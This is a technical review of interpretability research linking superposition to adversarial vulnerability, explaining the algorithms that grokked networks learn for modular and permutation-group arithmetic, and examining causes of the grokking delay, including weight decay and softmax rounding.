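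The attacker gains less if the budget limits the overall (ℓ2) change to the activations. Interference then multiplies the attacker's reach by √(1 + 400 × 0.05²) = √2. The number under the root is the sum of feature j's squared dot products with all features, including itself. Averaged over all features, this sum is at least the number of features per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues first connected superposition to adversarial examples, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They listed how strongly each input affects the readout of the first feature. Without superposition the list is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), and with it more like (1, s, −s, s, …), where s is small. They then attacked small networks with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient attacks often failed because most output units were at zero and gave no gradient, so they calculated the best attack on each feature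 and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More data would not necessarily reduce this vulnerability, because superposition can be the best strategy even with unlimited data if features are rarely active.

Xie, Yi and colleagues had already argued more generally, in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), that fragility is an unavoidable result of how classifiers compress their inputs.

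### Changing how often features are active

Gorton and Lewis extended the toy experiment. Each of their models compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct the inputs. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero. When features are seldom active together, they can overlap in the hidden units without adding much reconstruction error, so raising the sparsity increases superposition. They trained 30 models, with the share of active features ranging from 100% down to 10%, and attacked each one by adding a little noise and then taking a single gradient step.

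Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features had settled into opposite pairs. This dip may occur because activating one feature in a pair pushes the readout of the other below zero, and the output layer turns negative values into zero.

Varying sparsity to control superposition also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis tested models on inputs as sparse as their training inputs, so models with different amounts of superposition also faced different inputs. They acknowledge this and argue that it should work against their result, since sparse inputs leave more output units at zero, where small changes have no effect. The argument is reasonable for that effect of sparsity, but it does not rule out others.

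They also trained models on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these models had less superposition and were less vulnerable. This comparison keeps the data distribution fixed, but adversarial training directly optimizes for robustness, so the drop in superposition could be a side effect. The adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the features' arrangement matters as well as their number.

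They believed they were the first to show that robustness affects superposition. Elhage and colleagues had already tried adversarial training briefly and found that it reduced superposition, although eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

### Indirect signs in ResNet18

Nobody knows the true features of a network trained on photographs, so Gorton and Lewis needed a proxy for superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one feature.

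Gorton and Lewis applied the autoencoders to ResNet18 networks that another group had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this to mean that those networks had less superposition, and could think of no other change that would produce the result. But a robust network might combine its features in more regular ways, which would make it easier to reconstruct even if the feature directions overlapped as much as before.

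They also counted active dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for images altered by PGD. The superposition account predicts a rise, because an attacker who exploits interference would nudge many features at once. However, adversarial images also produce unusual activations, which an autoencoder may need more entries to describe. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would help to distinguish between these explanations.

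Single-step attacks raised the count in the last stage to only 128. If they also fooled the network, as such attacks often do, then misclassification does not require a large rise in active features.

### Removing the bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues designed a toy task in which they could change the number of dimensions directly. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions, then scores each class. An attack counts as successful only if the network's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same.

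The best attack from class s to class t is the one that raises the score of t most relative to that of s. If Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions that the network uses to score the two classes, a change δ shifts the difference in scores by (wₜ − wₛ) · Wₑδ. For a fixed ℓ2 budget, the shift is largest when

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. The network writes and reads each class along the same direction:

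- class 1: (1, 0)
- class 2: (0, 1)
- class 3: (1, −1)/√2

The best attack for turning class 1 into class 2 changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. It changes the evidence for class 3 most, although that evidence does not affect whether class 1 or class 2 has more. If class 3 had the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead, the attack would not change the evidence for class 3 at all. Both networks compress three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone does not determine the attack.

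PGD attacks closely matched the predicted direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the difference in scores is exactly the predicted direction whether or not features overlap. In the 90-class network, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs had a similarity of 0.79, and one that doesn't use gradients had 0.55.

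Removing the compression gave better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget that Stevinson and colleagues tried. An attacker could change the network's answer only by giving another class the most evidence, which also changed the correct answer.

Fewer dimensions also mean a smaller network, so Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes as well. The table shows accuracy under attack.

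| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes changes the task, but the table also allows a comparison between similar tasks. A network with five dimensions for five classes scored 92.0%, while networks with two dimensions scored 75.8% on four classes and 31.0% on six. Sparsity cannot explain that difference. Networks with one class per dimension scored below 100% even though no attack succeeded without compression, perhaps because this measure also counts inputs the network misclassified before the attack.

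In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. This constraint changes the overlap of one class without changing the data or the number of dimensions, so it isolates the mechanism better than varying sparsity does.

### Why some attacks transfer

Rotating all of a network's directions together leaves their dot products unchanged. Two networks with the same arrangement of features, up to a rotation, therefore have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to be active together, then training ten networks from different random starts in each condition:

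- **Independent inputs:** the networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- **Paired classes:** the arrangements were more alike, and 33% transferred.
- **All classes linked in a ring:** the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

Networks in the first condition learned the same task from the same kind of data but shared almost no adversarial examples. Similar data are therefore not always enough for adversarial examples to transfer, so the features account's explanation of transfer needs a further condition.

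### Vision transformers remain vulnerable without a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, with a bottleneck just before the layer that scores the classes. For each successful attack, they compared how much the change in pixels moved the score of each class c with the prediction from overlap, w_c · (wₜ − wₛ). They left out the original and target classes, which would have matched automatically. For example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse, as the overlaps predicted.

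The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The last three columns come from an appendix and show accuracy on clean images, on images altered by a PGD attack of 2/255 per pixel, and on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur.

| Dimensions for 10 classes | Correlation with prediction | Clean | Under attack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
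| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The account predicts the falling correlation, since less overlap leaves less of a pattern to find. Poor accuracy at the tightest bottleneck does not explain the fall, because ResNet-50 networks showed the same trend, from 0.80 to 0.33, with clean accuracy above 94% throughout. But some of the correlation is built into the comparison, because both lists use the same class directions, and in two dimensions a successful attack has few ways to move the internal state.

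The column for accuracy under attack is harder to reconcile with the toy results. In the toy task, giving each class its own dimension eliminated adversarial examples. In the vision transformers, it raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Without the bottleneck, the attack made the model misclassify about 85% of the images it had classified correctly before, slightly more than the 80% with the tightest bottleneck.

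Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that the bottleneck does not cause vulnerability simply by making the network less capable. If it did, accuracy under attack would have followed accuracy on corrupted images. The figures also show that something other than crowding among the final class directions is enough to make these networks vulnerable.

That something could still be superposition, because a vision transformer has twelve layers before the bottleneck, and many features may overlap in them. The attack was also strong enough to push every network's accuracy close to chance, which may hide differences in the smallest change needed to fool each one. Accuracy at a single attack budget is not enough to check either possibility.

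The same limit applies to an experiment without an added bottleneck. Increasing the weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities, but the correlation concerns the form of the attacks, and they do not report whether attacks became easier.

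### A primary cause or one of several

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. Apart from their experiments, their main reason is that it could explain every related phenomenon they know of. On this account, for instance, perturbations look like noise because they activate many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target, and networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features. But these findings were all known before Gorton and Lewis explained them, and rival accounts also explain several. Gorton and Lewis concede, too, that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes without a way to change it in real networks.

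Stevinson and colleagues make the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. They suggest that it may dominate when a network is short of capacity and matter less elsewhere, because an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input. The evidence fits this claim better. The toy networks show that superposition is sufficient, and softmax regression shows that it is not necessary, since it has adversarial examples despite having no hidden layer in which to compress features. The results from vision transformers do not establish how much superposition contributes in larger networks.

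### Does robustness require less superposition?

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a new measure. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of a layer's total activation and then the effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

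If 100 features are equally active, F is 100, and rarely used features add little to it. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models, where the true amount was known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

Adversarial training increased superposition in some cases and decreased it in others. The number of effective features as much as doubled on two-class tasks but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Larger networks tended to gain features and small ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, but the number in the deep layers grew as much as fourfold.

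Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. It does refute the prediction that robust networks always have less superposition. But superposition could still cause vulnerability, since adversarial training might remove other weaknesses or rearrange the features so that their overlaps do less damage. The finding may also be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 results, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and Bereska and colleagues would expect features to decrease on harder tasks.

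Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, returned to the toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units to find which features adversarial training removes. Elimadi made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested. Elimadi equates these with non-robust features and concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding them.

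The link is weaker than the exact match suggests. A weak feature in this experiment never exceeds 0.2, while the attack budget, set at 10% of the average input's length, is about 1. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and the model loses little by dropping them all. The models also reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so the weak features, unlike non-robust features, do not predict a label.

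Elimadi then tested a real language model, GPT-2 Small, in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026). The attacks altered the numbers that represent each token inside the model, not the text. Adversarial training reduced the damage by 78%. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error fell by only 2.65%, while the number of features active in a task that involves completing sentences with the right name fell by 26%. These changes are in the same direction as those Gorton and Lewis found, but they are again effects of robustness on the model's features.

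### The missing experiment

To find out how much superposition contributes, researchers would have to reduce it in a full-size network without adversarial training, keep the data the same, and then attack the network. Bereska and colleagues suggest reducing it through the architecture, for example with softmax linear units, activation functions intended to discourage features from sharing neurons.

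The change would have to reach every layer, because separating the classes in the last layer helped the vision transformers so little. A fair comparison would also need networks with similar clean accuracy, and a control network with an equally strong constraint that does not change the overlaps. Researchers would measure the smallest perturbation that fools each network, using several kinds of attack in case the new design merely obscures the gradient.

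If superposition is the primary cause, that perturbation should grow almost as much as it does after adversarial training. A smaller increase would mean that superposition is a contributing cause and would give an estimate of its share. If the overlaps clearly shrank but the perturbation did not grow at all, the toy mechanism would probably have little to do with that network's adversarial examples.

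## Reading the algorithm out of networks that have grokked

Networks that learn modular addition are easier to study than image networks, whose features are unknown. Researchers understand the task completely and can list every possible input, so they can check a proposed algorithm in detail. Even so, they have inferred different algorithms from very similar networks.

What a grokked network computes and why it generalises so late are separate questions. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) suggest that circuits may determine what a network learns, while the weight norm may determine when it generalises. Their only evidence for a link between circuits and the weight norm is that both change in the same period of training.

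### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network fitted those pairs quickly but needed about 10,000 passes through the data to generalise. They then worked out from its weights that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

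For a modulus P and a frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The frequency is how many times the numbers from 0 to P − 1 go round the circle. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Represent a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over several frequencies.

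A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores highest.

For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. At k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. The table shows the scores at this frequency and at k = 2.

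| Candidate answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would put the right answer only 0.0015 ahead. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

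### Evidence for the Fourier algorithm

A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the inputs, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network used five of those. This regularity was suggestive but did not show what the network did with the waves.

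The output scores gave more specific evidence. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

Nanda and colleagues used ablation to test whether the network depended on these waves. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

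They also turned these ablations into progress measures, quantities that change steadily before test accuracy jumps. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the outputs, and *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memorisation and rises as it shifts to the Fourier circuit.

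During the first 1,400 passes through the data, excluded loss fell and restricted loss stayed high, as expected if the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while test loss stayed flat. The circuit was therefore forming long before the network generalised. Test loss dropped suddenly only after 9,400 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised solution.

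Nanda and colleagues could calculate these measures only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the jump would come. The best measure also depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a measure of whether a few frequencies dominate tracks grokking well for modular addition, but that a measure of whether the waves are mostly cosines or mostly sines works better for modular multiplication.

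Other kinds of network learn similar waves. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes them in networks that read their inputs one at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But networks can use the same waves in different ways.

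### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. The clock has to compute products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), which a transformer can do with its attention heads. Zhong and colleagues removed that ability by holding a transformer's attention constant while training it on addition modulo 59. The network still placed the numbers on circles and learned the task, but it used a different algorithm, which they called the "pizza".

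The pizza algorithm averages the points for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum from the line nearest to the midpoint, as if the circle were a pizza cut into slices. The two algorithms give these scores:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

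The extra factor is the same for every candidate c, so it changes the margin by which the top answer wins but not which answer that is. Modulo 7, both 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 give 2. At k = 1, the factor is 0.22 for 3 and 6 and 0.90 for 4 and 5, so a pizza network's scores are about four times as large for the second pair, while a clock network's scores are the same for both.

If two numbers are opposite each other, as 1 and 7 are on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the method fails. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency are closer together at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

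The scores can distinguish the two algorithms, but frequency structure cannot, because both use circles. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also compared how a small change to each input's embedding affected a score. The pizza algorithm treats the two inputs symmetrically, so the effects should match, while the clock algorithm's multiplication makes them differ. The similarity between the effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

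Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to mix the two. Many others fitted neither clearly, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers and about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. Two slightly different networks may therefore use different algorithms.

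### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Networks trained to combine these shuffles also grok.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the Fourier algorithm is a special case of a method that works for any group. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations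 and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

In a network trained on S₅, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss. The embeddings used only the 17 of 120 available dimensions that belong to those two representations. Other networks learned different representations, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but not the exact circuits.

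Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found a different algorithm, one based on cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 shuffles that leave card 5 where it is. Its cosets divide the 120 shuffles into sets of equal size, such as the 24 that move card 5 to position 1. There are 25 ways to pair a card with a position, and knowing which pairs are true of the final order is enough to identify the shuffle.

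One neuron might help to check whether two shuffles together move card 5 to position 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 5 to position m, and the second moves whatever is at position n to position 1. Card 5 then ends up at position 1 only if m = n. The neuron can test this with addition. Each position has a different number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). The second shuffle adds the number for n, and the first subtracts the number for m. The result is zero only when the positions match, so the network does not have to multiply matrices.

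Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Stander and colleagues proved that the number of cosets shared by ab and c can correlate with the trace, so the match that Chughtai and colleagues found in the output scores favours neither account. Stander and colleagues relied instead on findings that the matrix account had not predicted. In the vast majority of neurons in 228 networks, each input's contribution was almost constant within every coset of some subgroup.

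They also tested the coset account by changing the neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero. According to the coset account, it only matters whether the two inputs' contributions to a neuron sum to zero, so replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should do no harm. When they made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution lowered accuracy to 0%, because the two contributions no longer cancelled, while reversing both signs had no effect.

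These interventions were weaker evidence for the coset account than they seemed. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on a network they knew could not fit that account, the results still favored it.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that connects the two accounts. In one four-dimensional representation of S₅, every matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors, much as turning a tetrahedron can swap its corners. They call such a collection a ρ-set. Each neuron's weights depend on a pair of vectors from the set, and a complete circuit needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. Any neuron with both the matrix property Chughtai and colleagues described and the coset property Stander and colleagues described must have weights of this form. Both groups had described individual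 neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together.

The ρ-sets also explained why Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set for the more common representation has five vectors, so a circuit needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has ten, so a circuit needs 100.

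### Proof as a test of an interpretation

Wu and colleagues compared interpretations by the accuracy each could guarantee. Their program takes a network's weights and an interpretation, and builds an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the smallest lead the right answer could have in the idealised network, and the largest possible difference between the two networks' scores. If the lead is larger than the difference, the real network must get that pair right. The share of pairs that meet this condition is the real network's guaranteed minimum accuracy. A false interpretation cannot inflate this minimum, because the program allows for every difference between the two networks.

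Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy without any interpretation, so an interpretation is useful here only if it makes the calculation faster. The table gives averages over 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it does not specify how the neurons multiply the matrices.

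The average for ρ-sets combines guarantees near 100% for about half the networks with guarantees of 0% for the rest. Many of the networks at 0% departed from the interpretation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks with no such departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore showed that the interpretation had gaps, which researchers could then look for.

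A high guarantee is strong evidence for an interpretation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it, because the ranking depends on completeness as well as truth. A true but incomplete description can score zero. The coset account leaves many weights unspecified, so the program has to use worst-case values for them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

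### One template for several algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for what the clock and pizza algorithms have in common. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and only 10 belongs to both cosets.

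A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a particular frequency. A neuron responds to one such group, and neurons at other frequencies respond to different groups that also contain the right answer. Adding their outputs makes the right answer stand out. Clock and pizza networks implement this method in different ways.

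McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four random frequencies are enough to give at least a 50% chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically.

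McCracken and colleagues then replaced the neurons in networks of up to four layers with fitted waves, and in most cases the networks kept their accuracy. After the first layer, transformers needed more complicated waves than simpler networks did. The researchers could not explain why networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every possible frequency instead of a few.

The common template is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will use, but not whether the network will be more confident about 4 + 5 than about 3 + 6. That depends on whether it uses the pizza or the clock algorithm. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group. For permutations, the conjecture relies on the coset account of Stander and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues found to be incomplete.

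### When several explanations pass the same tests

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence fits only that explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, is about whether mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks, produces identifiable explanations.

A network may contain more than one circuit for the same task. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One circuit could check for "at least one, but not both", and another for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". If the network contains both, and either can produce the output alone, each passes a test of sufficiency. Removing either one doesn't change the output, because the other still works. A researcher who found only one could easily mistake it for the whole algorithm.

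The dispute over S₅ showed that a mechanism can remain ambiguous even when researchers agree about which neurons matter. Stander and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. Their own interventions did not decide between the rival explanations, because a network that did not fit the coset account responded similarly. Zhong and colleagues had a crucial experiment, because the clock and pizza formulas predict different scores for the same pairs of numbers.

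Another way to limit the ambiguity is to predict part of the solution before training. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used only the symmetry and multiplication table of S₅ to calculate that a network's embeddings should end up in one of two 16-dimensional subspaces of the 120-dimensional input space, one for each four-dimensional representation. A random network has about 13% of its embedding in such a subspace. After ordinary training, the median was 90.5%.

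Jeong and colleagues also calculated how well a network could do with less information. Every shuffle is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps of two cards it takes. A network that receives only the parity of each input can work out whether the answer is even or odd, but 60 possible answers remain, so its accuracy over all pairs cannot exceed 1 in 60, whatever its later layers do. This limit holds for every network restricted in this way, whereas the guarantees of Wu and colleagues each apply to one particular network.

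The predicted subspace shows which information a network keeps but not how the network combines it, so it cannot distinguish multiplying matrices from comparing cosets. The theory also does not predict which of the two subspaces a particular network will use. The neuron counts that Wu and colleagues calculated suggest an answer, since one of the two four-dimensional representations needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100.

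## Intervening on training to find what causes the delay in grokking

In the 2022 paper that introduced grokking, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as division modulo 97. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of all possible pairs of numbers and fitted them in under 1,000 steps, but it needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half.

During the plateau the training loss is already near zero, so it does little to favour one way of fitting the data over another. In 2022, Power and colleagues found that weight decay helped more than the other changes they tried, which made the size of the weights an obvious candidate for the cause of the delay. But Prieto and colleagues point out that the same paper also reported grokking without regularisation when the training set was large enough.

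### What each account predicts

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues plotted loss against weight norm. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, call the result the LU mechanism, after the shapes of the two curves. Training loss is L-shaped, high for very small weights and near zero for all larger ones. Test loss is U-shaped, and lowest in a middle range called the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with large weights fits its training data long before it reaches that zone, and then has to wait for weight decay to shrink it. If weight decay is the only force left, the norm falls exponentially at some rate γ, and the wait is

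t ≈ ln(starting norm / target norm) / γ

Halving the weight decay halves γ and doubles the delay. Starting at four times the target norm instead of twice also doubles the delay.

Varma and colleagues' circuit-efficiency account also relies on weight decay, which eventually favours a generalising circuit because it needs smaller weights than a memorising one. That advantage depends on the amount of training data, because memorising needs larger weights with every extra example, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Below some critical number of examples, memorising therefore needs smaller weights than generalising. When Varma and colleagues continued training grokked networks on fewer examples than this, the networks went back to memorising, as predicted, a reversal the researchers named ungrokking.

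Kumar and colleagues explained the delay without weight decay. They trained two-layer networks to fit a polynomial by plain gradient descent, and varied a constant that multiplied the network's output. When this constant is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the network keeps its initial features, which is known as lazy training. Changing the constant changed the length of the delay, as they had predicted. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, notes that their account also requires initial features that suit the task poorly, and a training set large enough for the network to eventually learn better ones but small enough to fit without them.

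Other work supports part of this account. Bertolotti and Cazzola report that Mohamadi and colleagues showed that networks confined to the lazy phase fail at modular addition unless they train on nearly all the pairs.

### How rounding can stop learning

Prieto and colleagues investigated why many networks never grok without weight decay. Their explanation starts with the softmax, the formula that turns a network's output scores, or logits, into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Programs usually subtract the largest logit first, so the top answer contributes e⁰ = 1 to the total, and an answer whose logit is g lower contributes e⁻ᵍ.

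If a network is choosing between two answers and the right one's logit is 10 higher, the sum is 1 + e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.0000454. The loss is the logarithm of that sum, about 0.0000454, which is small but still produces a gradient. If training then doubles both logits, the lead grows to 20 and the wrong answer adds only e⁻²⁰, about two billionths, to the sum. The next 32-bit floating-point number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the computer rounds the sum to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient for the right answer both become zero.

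Prieto and colleagues put the 32-bit cut-off at 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can represent. But computers normally round to the nearest representable number, so a term added to 1 disappears only if it is no more than half that gap, or 2⁻²⁴. The table uses this stricter cut-off.

| Number format | Largest term lost when added to 1 | Lead at which a wrong answer disappears |
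|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2⁻¹¹ | 7.6 |
| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 2⁻⁵³ | 36.7 |

Extra numerical precision only postpones the problem. Networks with a small enough training set stalled even in 64-bit arithmetic, before making any progress on unseen pairs.

The wrong answers still receive a tiny gradient after the rounding, so Prieto and colleagues tested whether losing the gradient for the right answer was enough to stop learning. When they set that gradient to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

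They traced the growing logits to a shortcut in training, which can scale up the outputs by enlarging the weights. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every output by cᴸ. With three layers, making each weight 26% larger doubles the logits. After networks had fitted their training data, the updates increasingly pointed in the direction that scales up all the weights, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it in the output layers.

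Prieto and colleagues then tried to block the problem at two points:

- **StableMax** replaces eˣ in the softmax with x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. For logits of 10 and −10, the two terms then differ by a factor of 121 instead of 485 million. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 now grokked without regularisation, where the ordinary softmax had left them at chance.
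- **⊥Grad** removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so training cannot lower the loss just by scaling them up. With this method, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps and skipped the usual period of overfitting.

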